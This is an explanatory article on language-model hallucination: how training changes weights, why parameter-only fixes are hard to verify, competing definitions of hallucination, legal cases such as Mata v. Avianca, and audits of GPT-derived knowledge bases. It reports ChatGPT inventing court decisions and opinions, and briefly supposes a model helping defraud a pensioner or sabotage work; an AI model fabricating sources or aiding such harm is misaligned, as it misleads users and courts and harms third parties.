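# Hallucination and missing common sense in language models, and why fixes made only in the weights are hard to verify

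## How a language model stores knowledge and how training changes it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Many people now put factual questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on models of this kind. These models can produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. For example, a model can name the wrong capital for a country or cite a book that nobody wrote. Some models also make mistakes about everyday physical matters that a small child takes for granted. Developers usually respond by training the model further, which changes the numbers inside it. They then have to find out whether the change corrected the error and left everything else alone. How hard that is depends on what those numbers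 are and how training changes them.

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens. Given a passage such as "The capital of Australia is", the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

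A model needs facts to predict the next word well, even though the task doesn't explicitly ask for them. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) give the example "London is the biggest city in". A crude predictor that only counts three-word sequences can use only "city in", and may well continue with "India". A predictor that reliably continues with "England" has to carry forward something about London. Web pages and books contain countless openings like this one, and a model lowers its error by learning the geography, biography and football history needed to continue them. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from this learned material alone, without documents or tools.

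Next-token prediction rewards agreement with the text, even when the text is wrong. The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hanada shows that this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. So if three in ten otherwise indistinguishable passages name Sydney as Australia's capital, the best-scoring model gives Sydney a probability of 0.3.

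A language model can be fluent without being accurate. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal linguistic competence (command of the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using language in the world, which draws on knowledge and reasoning). They argue that next-word prediction lets a model master the first but not necessarily the second. The models they assessed are now old, but the distinction still explains why good grammar is no evidence that a statement is true.

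An early example shows that a language model can give the right kind of answer but still get the fact wrong. Hanada reprints some answers from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and had trained on 8 million web documents. OpenAI left out Wikipedia because it tends to contain the answers to test questions. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, GPT-2 answered California, with a probability of 59%. Asked which state forms the western boundary of Montana, it answered Montana, with a probability of 52%. It was right on about 4% of the whole test, and on about 63% of the 1% of questions where its probability was highest. Those scores are only of historical interest, but even when GPT-2 was wrong, it named a state when asked about a state and an actor when asked about an actor.

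### Parameters, layers and activations

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine the model's output. The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. The parameters are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. In the Transformer, the design behind GPT and most later language models, each layer also has an attention step, which lets the calculation at one token use information from the tokens before it.

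The last layer leaves a list of numbers, h, that summarises the passage so far. A final matrix W and a list b, the same for every passage, turn h into one score per vocabulary token:

scores = W h + b

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. In the largest GPT-2, each of the 48 layers produces 1,600 of them per token. The model uses the same weights to compute new activations for each input. No weight has a label such as "Canberra", and finding which layers matter most for a given fact is a research question.

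Anyone who has the model can record its activations, and the simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe. An experimenter runs the model on, say, a thousand statements, half of them true, and records the activations at one layer. She then fits one coefficient per activation so that the weighted sum is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the sum also separates true from false statements that weren't used in the fitting, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that correlated with truth in that sample. Hanada describes a similar method, which takes a network that recognises English handwriting, keeps its hidden layers, and replaces only the last step so that it reads German or Spanish. A probe also adds a new last step to existing layers, but its purpose is to test what information they contain. A successful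 probe doesn't show whether the model itself uses that information when it produces an answer.

### Training stages and the update rule

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue this next-token training on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts with answers that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the tokens of well-rated answers more probable and those of badly rated answers less so. The scoring procedure may be a second model that imitates human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum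 is correct. Hanada reports that, according to OpenAI, the company made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a pretrained model on conversations that human trainers wrote and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Whatever the stage, the weights change by the same basic rule, which practical systems refine in various ways:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The loss is a single number that measures the error on the current examples. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, or learning rate, is a positive number that sets how far the weights move. It has to be small because the gradient describes only the slope at the current position. Hanada compares the procedure to searching for the bottom of a valley in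 the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and a training run takes a great many steps.

This rule guarantees only that the loss on the current batch goes down if the step is small enough. The formula contains no term for any answer outside that batch.

### One correction, worked through

Suppose a model has only two possible continuations for "The capital of Australia is", and it scores Canberra 2.0 and Sydney 2.3. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^2.3 is about 9.97, Canberra gets a probability of 7.39 / 17.36 = 0.43 and Sydney gets 0.57. A program that takes the most probable token will print "Sydney".

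For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the scores has a simple form. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, derives it as the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, where the correct answer is 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. That gives 0.43 − 1 = −0.57 for Canberra and 0.57 − 0 = 0.57 for Sydney. Now take one step of size 1 directly on the scores:

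| | Score before | Probability before | Gradient | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.0 | 0.43 | −0.57 | 2.57 | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 2.3 | 0.57 | +0.57 | 1.73 | 0.30 |

The model now assigns Canberra the highest probability. A second step of the same kind would raise that probability to 0.81. Each step raises it by less than the last because the gradient is the gap between prediction and target, and that gap is shrinking.

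The example changed the scores directly, which training cannot do, because scores are not weights. The model computes them afresh for every input. Training has to change W, b or the layers that produce h, and the model uses those same numbers for every other answer. Adding 0.57 to Canberra's entry in b would raise its score by 0.57 after this prompt, but also after a cake recipe. Changing Canberra's row in W is more selective, since the effect depends on h, but a prompt with a similar h gets much of the same change. "The largest city in Australia is" probably has a similar h, and its correct answer is Sydney. Changes to earlier layers alter h itself, for this prompt and for others.

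Ren demonstrates the effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits. He made a single update on an image of a "4", using a large step to make the differences visible. The network then also gave the label 4 more probability for an image of a "9", which looks similar, while its output for a "0" hardly changed. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to language models. They separate two routes by which learning one token changes the prediction of another: the shared output matrix and the layers below it. They also note that, for one small step, other fine-tuning objectives amount to weighted combinations of the same token-level gradients. The problem is therefore not limited to the plain next-token loss.

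Spillover is any effect of a weight change on outputs the change was not aimed at. It happens because different outputs depend on the same weights, and this sharing also makes training worthwhile. A model that has learned to answer "Canberra" to one wording of a question should not still answer "Sydney" to "Which city is Australia's capital?", and a correction to the first wording reaches the second only through shared weights.

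### A row in a database

By comparison, a database might have one row per country and a column for the capital. If an editor changes Australia's entry from Sydney to Canberra, anyone with access can read the entry before and after the change. If the database keeps a log, the log includes the date and the editor's name, and restoring the old value takes one operation. Comparing the two versions also shows that the row for Brazil did not change.

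An engineer can also compare two versions of a model exactly, by subtracting the old weights from the new. The result is a list of up to billions of small, unlabeled differences, and nobody can tell from it which answers have changed. She can date the file as a whole, and she can go back to a saved copy, but that discards everything else the model learned in the same run. The model has no separate entry for Australia's capital that she could read, date or reverse by itself.

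### Adapters, and what counts as a parameter-only fix

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for large models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adapters. This method keeps an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. The dimension that B and A share, called the rank, can be as low as one or two. For GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

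An adapter is closer to the database row than ordinary fine-tuning is. It fits in a small file (35 megabytes in one GPT-3 setup, against 350 gigabytes for the full model), and subtracting BA restores the original weights. But this removes everything the adapter learned, not just one fact. A small adapter can also change many weights. The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, and in general all of its entries differ from zero, so even a rank-one adapter changes about 151 million weights in a 12,288 by 12,288 GPT-3 attention matrix. Developers can also merge the adapter into the original matrix before they deploy the model. *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, describes this step as part of the method because it avoids extra computation. Someone who receives only the merged file cannot subtract the adapter.

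A parameter-only fix corrects a model solely by changing its weights. The term covers fine-tuning on corrected answers, reinforcement learning that penalises false ones, and adapters, whether or not they are merged into the original weights. It also covers knowledge editing, which computes a change to selected weights so that the model states a new version of one fact. The term excludes methods that supply the correct information from outside while the model runs, such as a document in the prompt, a search tool or a database lookup. It also excludes worked examples in the prompt, since GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few of them without any change to its parameters.

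A developer may combine fine-tuning with an outside source of facts, for example by training a model to look up facts with a search engine. This is not a parameter-only fix, because a person can open and correct the document that states that Canberra is the capital of Australia. After a parameter-only fix, the running system stores the corrected fact only in its weights, so anyone who wants to check it has to question the model or study its internals.

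## What counts as a hallucination

To check whether a fix has reduced hallucinations, people first have to decide which outputs to count. Some of the clearest examples come from court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers pursuing an injury claim against the airline used ChatGPT for legal research. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such cases, they cited at least six court decisions that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The invented opinions also contained invented quotations and citations. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"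 In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It had grown from 149 in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December (*AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, eDiscovery Today, 2025). The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, a decline Charlotin largely credits to better models and tools. The real decline may be smaller. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database held only 690 two weeks before the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, most of the other 254 reached the database late, and more cases from recent quarters may still arrive.

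The count also depends on which cases the person counting includes. Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes both suspected and confirmed cases, and his list reached 100 in October 2026. Neither list shows how often models invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fakes the courts missed.

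### From mistranslation to false statements

In psychology, a hallucination is a false perception of an object or event (Alansari and Luqman, 2025, *Large Language Models Hallucination*). In language research, the word first meant a translation unrelated to its source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this use to Lee and colleagues (2019), who studied how altering an input sentence could make a system produce such a translation.

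Summarization researchers then applied the word to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor contradicts. If an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast, a summary claiming the company beat the forecast contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds the company's founding year, when the article doesn't give one, contains an extrinsic hallucination, even if the year is right.

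The errors in the Avianca filing differ in a similar way. Charlotin lists ten items of fabricated case law, seven misrepresentations of case law and one item of false quotations. A reader can refute a misrepresentation by reading the real opinion, much as an editor checks a summary against the article, but can't do this for *Varghese* because no such opinion exists.

Chatbots made the older definitions too narrow, because people often ask questions without supplying a document. Researchers widened "source" to include reference works and general knowledge, and in many recent papers a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) include both the old and new uses in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, which describes three types of hallucination. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied, as when a summary changes the name of the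 user's friend from Hill to Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model said earlier. Their example is an answer about the head of the NBA that begins with Adam Silver and later switches to his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge, such as naming the wrong mother for a medieval king of Portugal.

Alansari and Luqman describe another common scheme, which divides false statements about the world into contradictions of known facts and fabrications that nobody can verify. Their example of a contradiction is that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia, and their example of a fabrication is that a Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. The second example doesn't fit the definition of a fabrication well, because anyone can verify that nobody has been to Mars. It differs from the Jeddah error because the model invented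 a specific person and date. The missing court decisions are fabrications in the same sense.

The same output can count as a hallucination under one of these uses of the term but not under another. Liu and colleagues point out that a model might therefore improve on a test of summaries while getting worse on a test of facts. They add that a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% means little unless the reader knows which kind the researchers measured.

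### The reference-world definition

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who calls an output a hallucination should first state what they are judging it against. Their definition has four main parts:

- The reference world, W, holds what counts as true for the task. Formally it is a triple (S, H, R): the possible states of the world, the possible histories of the interaction (instructions, dialogue, logs), and the rules for which combinations of the two are admissible. In practice W can be a document, a database or a chess position together with the rules of chess.
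- The view function, V(W, x), picks out the part of W that the model can see when it responds to an input x.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source prevails when two of them disagree.
- The truth function, T, takes a single claim c and returns true, false or unknown, given W, P and x.

Let C(y) be the set of separate factual claims that a reader can find in an output y. Then:

y is a hallucination with respect to W and P if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

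Suppose a user asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism. The reference world is the official Nobel record. V is empty because the model has only its parametric knowledge. P ranks the record above the model's memory, so the record settles who won. Murakami does write such novels, but the claim that he won is false because the winner was Jon Fosse. One false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination.

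In another of their examples, a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, which it contradicts, but true if the reference is the real world. The definition leaves the choice of reference to the person who sets the task, and a bad choice produces bad verdicts. If the only reference were a document that names Sydney as Australia's capital, the answer "Canberra" would be a hallucination. Liu and colleagues accept this consequence. For open questions, which come with no complete reference, they recommend a limited and dated one, such as a Wikipedia snapshot, and claim to measure only consistency with it.

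Whether an invented citation counts as a hallucination can depend on the rules in R. A search that finds no *Varghese* proves the case doesn't exist only if the collection is complete. The list of Nobel winners is complete, but a given legal database may lack some real decisions. Without a rule that the collection is complete, a missing case should be judged "unknown", and this definition doesn't count unknown claims as hallucinations.

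### Errors, stale facts and lies

Many bad answers contain no false claim about the world. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France replies "The capital of a European country," which is true but useless. Liu and colleagues also distinguish hallucinations from planning errors. In their example, an agent (a model that operates software) is told to click "Submit" on a payment page that has only "Confirm" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent hallucinates if it reports that a Submit button is available, but makes a planning error if it identifies the buttons correctly and presses the wrong one.

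Other researchers use the word far more broadly. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set that counts faulty reasoning and disobeyed instructions as hallucinations. Items of these two kinds make up 5,437 of the 9,448, including 66 that test whether the model avoids commas. A comma in one of those answers raises the model's hallucination rate even if the answer states nothing false. Anyone comparing rates from different tests has to check what each one counts as a hallucination.

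Outdated facts are harder to classify. A model whose training text ended in mid-2023 might name Annie Ernaux when asked today for the latest winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. She won in 2022, so the answer was correct when the training text ended but is false now, and the verdict depends on the date of the reference. Wu and colleagues put wrong and outdated knowledge in the same category. By a current reference, the Ernaux answer is a hallucination but not a fabrication, because it once had a sound basis. The truth function returns "false" for both Ernaux and Murakami, so it doesn't separate outdated answers from fabricated ones, a distinction that matters to a developer deciding what to correct.

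The definition also doesn't cover intent. On the usual account, a liar states something she believes to be false and wants others to believe it. In *Mata*, ChatGPT and the lawyers both falsely claimed that *Varghese* was a real case. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing their "conscious avoidance" of the truth and their misleading statements to the court. To show that a model had lied, a researcher would need evidence beyond the text about what the model computed as it produced the claim.

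Liu and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what counts as a hallucination. They describe it as an inaccurate internal picture of the world and exclude cases where training has taught a model to sound confident when it is uncertain. But their formal test evaluates only the output, and they concede elsewhere that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by overstating what it can know. The formal test is more useful than the description because anyone with the output and the reference can apply it.

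### Lucky guesses, fiction and false premises

Suppose a model has no reliable information about who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and guesses Jon Fosse. The guess is correct, so it is not a hallucination, even though the model had no better basis for naming Fosse than Haruki Murakami. The older standard for summaries is stricter and counts a true statement as a hallucination if the source document doesn't support it. A lawyer who confirms that a model's citation matches a real case still doesn't know how the model arrived at it.

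Whether fiction written on request counts as a hallucination depends on which reference applies. A novelist who asks for an imaginary precedent about an airline could use *Varghese*, because the case exists inside her story. If a lawyer copies the same paragraph into a brief, the court records become the reference and the claim is false. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this difference, called Whiteboard. It scores novelty that the prompt permits as imagination and unsupported invention as hallucination. The boundary is unclear even to people. The human annotators accepted about a fifth of the unsupported content as permissible, and the share hardly varied with the type of hallucination.

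Some questions rest on a false premise. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who states that Freedonia is on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. Freedonia is a fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, and the model has retrieved a document describing it as fictional and without a capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million inhabitants. Both claims about Freedstadt are false because the conflict policy ranks the document above the user's question. If the policy let the user's premise stand, as it might in a game, no record of a capital would contradict the answer, and the truth function would return "unknown".

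Liu and colleagues label the claim about two million inhabitants "unknown" because no document gives the population of the fictional country. This seems too lenient. If Freedonia has no capital because it is fictional, it has no inhabitants either. Their label also means that an answer consisting only of the population claim would not count as a hallucination, even though the model made up the number.

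Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treat all unverifiable content as hallucination. They want a clear standard, but acknowledge that theirs also covers content that may be sensible but that nobody can verify yet, such as a new idea for a research paper. The choice matters most for invented details that no record covers. If ChatGPT had attributed an invented remark to a real judge at a hearing that nobody transcribed, opposing counsel could not have proved the remark false. Zhang and colleagues would call it a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues would not. A test that reports false and unverifiable claims separately lets readers apply either rule.

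Hedged claims cause a different problem. Liu and colleagues warn evaluators not to treat "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true". Their definition excludes vague hedges and includes only statements that they consider falsifiable, such as "X is 70% likely to be true". But a single outcome can't refute such a statement, because a 70% chance may have been reasonable even if X turns out to be false. An evaluator would have to collect many such statements and check whether about 70% of them came true. This is a test of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a model is right, and it can't be done under a definition that applies to one output at a time. And because vague hedges are excluded, a model could avoid having most of its outputs counted as hallucinations by adding "probably" to everything, although a lawyer who received "*Varghese* is probably on point" would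 be no better off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hedged and probabilistic claims may need separate rules.

### The dispute over the word

Some researchers prefer "confabulation", a medical term for how some patients with memory damage fill gaps with false memories they believe are real. The term compares the error to a failure of memory instead of perception, which suits a system that has no senses. *Confabulation* (2024) argues for the new term and claims that such output can be valuable, partly because it resembles storytelling. That suggests a more imaginative model would also be less trustworthy.

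Tang and colleagues tested this by giving 79 models the same 80 tasks and scoring each response for both imagination and hallucination. On all 55 tasks where the scores varied enough to compare, the more imaginative responses tended to contain less hallucination, with a median correlation of −0.63. The scoring may favour this result, because Whiteboard checks that the prompt supports a response before crediting it with imagination. Tang and colleagues tried to correct for this overlap, and they note that they found only a correlation. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that developers have to accept false claims to get imaginative responses.

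In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for the word "bullshit" instead of "hallucination". They use it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a short version of their argument in Scientific American, they write that Macbeth hallucinates a dagger because his normally reliable eyesight has gone wrong. A chatbot that produces a false sentence hasn't malfunctioned in this way, they say, because it always produces humanlike text without checking whether it is true. They conclude that chatbots bullshit even when their output is true. They also worry that "hallucination" makes people think of chatbots as minds and shifts the blame away from the people who build and use them.

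On this view, "bullshit" describes how an output came about, while "hallucination", as Liu and colleagues define it, describes how the output compares with a reference. *Varghese* was both. A correct citation that a model produced without any regard for its truth would be bullshit but not a hallucination. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) also favours "bullshit", arguing that the same process generates true and false outputs, so calling one of them a hallucination is a subjective judgement that a person makes afterwards. The judgement does come afterwards, but it needn't be subjective, since two people with the same list of Nobel winners will agree on whether Murakami is one. Researchers can use linear probes to investigate the separate question of whether true and false outputs also look the same inside the model.

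Frankfurt's account makes the charge of bullshit harder to sustain. He writes, in a passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter may not deceive anyone about the facts but necessarily tries to deceive them about what he is up to. It is doubtful that a chatbot tries to do this. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They are confident only that chatbots produce the soft kind. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) rejects the charge in Frankfurt's exact sense and notes that critics would have to broaden his concept to make it apply. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that a model can bullshit, because it can answer factual questions without first assessing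 whether its answers are true, but that it need not if it has suitable guardrails. If she is right, whether the label applies depends on how developers have built the particular system.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats hallucination as one of several forms of bullshit and proposes an index of how indifferent a model is to the truth. Another form is paltering, or misleading people with partial truths. For example, a legal brief might quote a real opinion accurately but leave out the sentence that defeats the client's argument. Each claim in the brief could be true, so it would contain no hallucination by the test of Liu and colleagues.

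## Human-curated knowledge as the standard of comparison

Researchers often judge answers about the world at large against human-curated knowledge, meaning facts that people have selected, recorded and can correct. For encyclopedic facts, they usually use Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. For everyday facts, which encyclopedias seldom mention, they have built separate collections such as Cyc, ConceptNet and ATOMIC.

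### What curation adds

Wikipedia's editors follow rules that exclude subjects that independent published sources haven't covered in some depth. The rules also require that readers can check claims against a published source, so an editor who witnessed an event can't add it on her word alone. The software keeps earlier versions of each article, with the date of every change and the account or IP address behind it. A reader who finds a false date can look up when it appeared, who added it and which source, if any, they cited, and then correct it.

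Wikidata stores facts in a form that programs can search. Every entity has an identifier (Australia is Q408 and Canberra is Q3114), and a statement, which researchers call a triple, links an entity to a value through a relation, as in "Australia, capital, Canberra". Editors can attach sources and dates to a statement, so they could record Melbourne as the seat of government until 1927 without contradicting the entry for Canberra. Many statements have no source, so a statement's presence in Wikidata doesn't prove that anyone checked it.

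Wikipedia is useful as a reference because readers can check its sources and edit history. A model's weights hold no such record, so readers couldn't check a model's claims this way even if it agreed with Wikipedia on every point.

### Writing down what everyone knows

People learn without an encyclopedia that a dropped cup falls and that compliments tend to please people. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to record such knowledge by hand. Its staff write each piece in formal logic, from which a program can derive further conclusions. *KNOW* (Bendiken, 2024), which proposes a simpler vocabulary of everyday concepts, describes Cyc as a decades-long effort with no end in sight.

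ConceptNet grew out of a project at MIT that began collecting everyday sentences from volunteers on the web in 1999. It links words and phrases through relations such as "used for" and "at location", so it can connect a knife with cutting. Later versions add material from dictionaries and other databases. ATOMIC, which researchers in Seattle published in 2019, covers events and social life. It holds about 877,000 short descriptions, written by crowd workers, of what tends to cause or follow an event. For example, someone who receives a compliment will probably return it.

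These collections are a weaker standard than an encyclopedia. Contributors mostly rely on their own judgement, because few people publish evidence for what everyone knows. Most entries are also generalisations with exceptions. If a model predicts that a shy person will change the subject after a compliment, its answer differs from the ATOMIC entry but isn't false. The collections work better as a source of test questions than as lists of truths.

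Bendiken argues that language models already encode much of the knowledge Cyc's staff spent decades recording, such as the facts that the noon sky is blue and that gravity pulls downwards. He doesn't measure how much, which would require tests of everyday reasoning because a model that can state a rule may still misapply it.

### Factual and broad misalignment

In AI research, "alignment" usually refers to whether a system behaves as people intend. Broad misalignment is harmful or deceptive behaviour across many unrelated tasks. A model that helps one user defraud a pensioner and another sabotage a colleague's work is broadly misaligned, even if all the facts it states are correct. Factual misalignment is a narrower term for disagreement between what a model states and human-curated knowledge. A chatbot that names Sydney as Australia's capital is factually misaligned, but it may otherwise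 be harmless.

Factual misalignment can be false content, skewed coverage or self-contradiction. An evaluator finds false content by comparing each claim with the reference. Skewed coverage appears only across many claims, each of which may be true. For example, to judge a list of great novelists that names only Americans, an evaluator needs some idea of what a fair list would be. An evaluator can find self-contradiction without an outside reference. If a model names Anna as Paul's only wife and later names Maria instead, at least one answer is false, but the evaluator can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

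### A hundred million statements from GPT-4.1

Most tests of factual knowledge use questions that people chose, so they miss errors on subjects the question writers didn't consider. GPTKB, a knowledge base project, takes its subjects from the model's answers instead. A program prompts the model for triples (subject, relation, object) about one entity, extracts the named entities from the answer, and repeats the process for each of them. It then merges relations and classes that have similar names. For version 1.5, this process produced about 100 million assertions on 6.1 million entities from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, at a cost of over $14,000.

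*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined a knowledge base elicited from a frontier language model, sampling 100 triples from each layer of the outward search that produced it. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each triple true, plausible or false using the top five web search results for its subject and object. It labelled 75% true, 5.5% plausible and 19.5% false.

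A model judged the assertions against a handful of web snippets, not Wikidata, so a true assertion could fail because the search found the wrong page. Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with the 90.2% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.1 on MMLU, a well-known academic test. But MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can guess or rule out answers, and many of its questions test reasoning. The 15-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much such tests overstate a model's knowledge.

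Accuracy varied somewhat by subject, from 75.7% true for locations to 67.5% for sports. Politics had the highest share of false assertions, at 27.3%, and no assertions rated plausible. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model mirrors polarised political discourse. That seems a lot to infer, because three false assertions out of only 11 would give exactly these percentages.

As the search moved outwards to more obscure entities, the share that also appeared in Wikidata fell, averaging 43% across layers. Surprisingly, the accuracy of the assertions stayed about the same. This may be because the program let the model choose which facts to state. For a small village, GPT-4.1 could give the country and region, while a question writer might have asked what year the village was founded. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would answer a given question about an obscure subject as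 reliably as one about a famous subject.

To see what the errors looked like, the auditors checked triples by hand until they had 50 they couldn't verify. In 32, the subject was real but the object was wrong, often because the model had named something related. For example, it named William McKinley, who represented Ohio in Congress in the nineteenth century, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. Nine triples had ambiguous, obscure or non-existent subjects. The other nine had odd relations, probably because the program had merged relations that only looked similar. The 25% that the judge didn't label true may therefore include some mistakes by the program as well as by GPT-4.1.

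### Contradictions and skews

If Paul is Anna's spouse, Anna is also Paul's spouse, but in GPTKB v1.5 only 16% of spouse assertions and 23% of sibling assertions appear in both directions. A missing assertion isn't a contradiction, since the program may not have obtained it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore took 100 spouse assertions without a counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases and no name in 13%. They count the remaining 78% as hallucinations. Remarriage could explain a few of these, and some of the original assertions may have been false. Even so, these answers are better evidence of self-contradiction than the missing entries.

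Other inconsistencies involve names. More than 4,000 assertions about family members connect a fictional character with a real person. For instance, the entry for Alexander Hamilton as a character in the musical *Hamilton* lists the historical Eliza as his wife. At least 2% of the entities are duplicates under another name. These findings fit poorly with the auditors' suggestion, based on the steady accuracy, that the model has an "internally consistent" body of knowledge.

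GPTKB v1.5 differs from Wikidata in both size and emphasis. Wikidata is much larger, with about 1.62 billion assertions on 113 million entities, but scholarly articles make up more than a third of its entities. In GPTKB v1.5, people are the largest group, at about 19%, followed by films and companies at a few percent or less. Its most frequent relations include some that require judging what matters, such as "notable work" and "notable for". American nationality accounts for 31.5% of the nationalities it records, although the United States has about 4% of the world's population.

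The gender figures show how hard it can be to interpret a skew. GPTKB v1.5 records 1.16 women for every man, while Wikidata records about 0.2. Ghosh and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that OpenAI actively corrected for gender bias. But GPT-4.1 stated a gender for only about 22% of the people, and among politicians it labelled about three women for every man. The model may instead mention gender more often when the person is a woman, as news articles about female politicians sometimes do. The ratio would then reflect when the model mentions gender rather than whom it has information about.

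### What GPTKB 2.0 changes

GPTKB v1.5 identified entities by name alone, which can cause confusion. "Munich" is both a city and a Steven Spielberg film, while "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" are the same place. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents GPTKB 2.0, which gives each entity an identifier and a short description, much as Wikidata does. When a name appears, a model compares its context with the descriptions of existing entities to determine whether it refers to one of them. In a comparison version that used names alone, the eurozone had 365 members. In GPTKB 2.0 it has 30 instead of the correct 21, partly because the knowledge base sometimes treats a country and its government as separate members.

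The new version holds 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. GPT-5.1 supplied the facts, a smaller model matched the names, and the whole run cost $6,992. Human judges checked 200 triples against the web and found 94.5% true and 2% false.

The accuracy figures for GPT-4.1 (75%) and GPT-5.1 (94.5%) are not directly comparable because the newer judges also saw a description of each subject, which told them, for example, which of several people called John Stewart a triple was about. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper on the project's website, reports that an automatic judge rated 92.8% of 1,000 triples true with the descriptions but only 80% without them. The 80% is the fairer figure to compare with the older 75%, though the two projects also differ in their judges and entities. The descriptions may also make the judge too generous, since GPT-5.1 wrote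 them.

Visitors to the GPTKB 2.0 website can trace how the program matched two names as synonyms, but GPTKB 2.0 has no sources for individual facts. Hu and colleagues describe it as an approximation of the model's factual beliefs and warn against treating it as a gold standard.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

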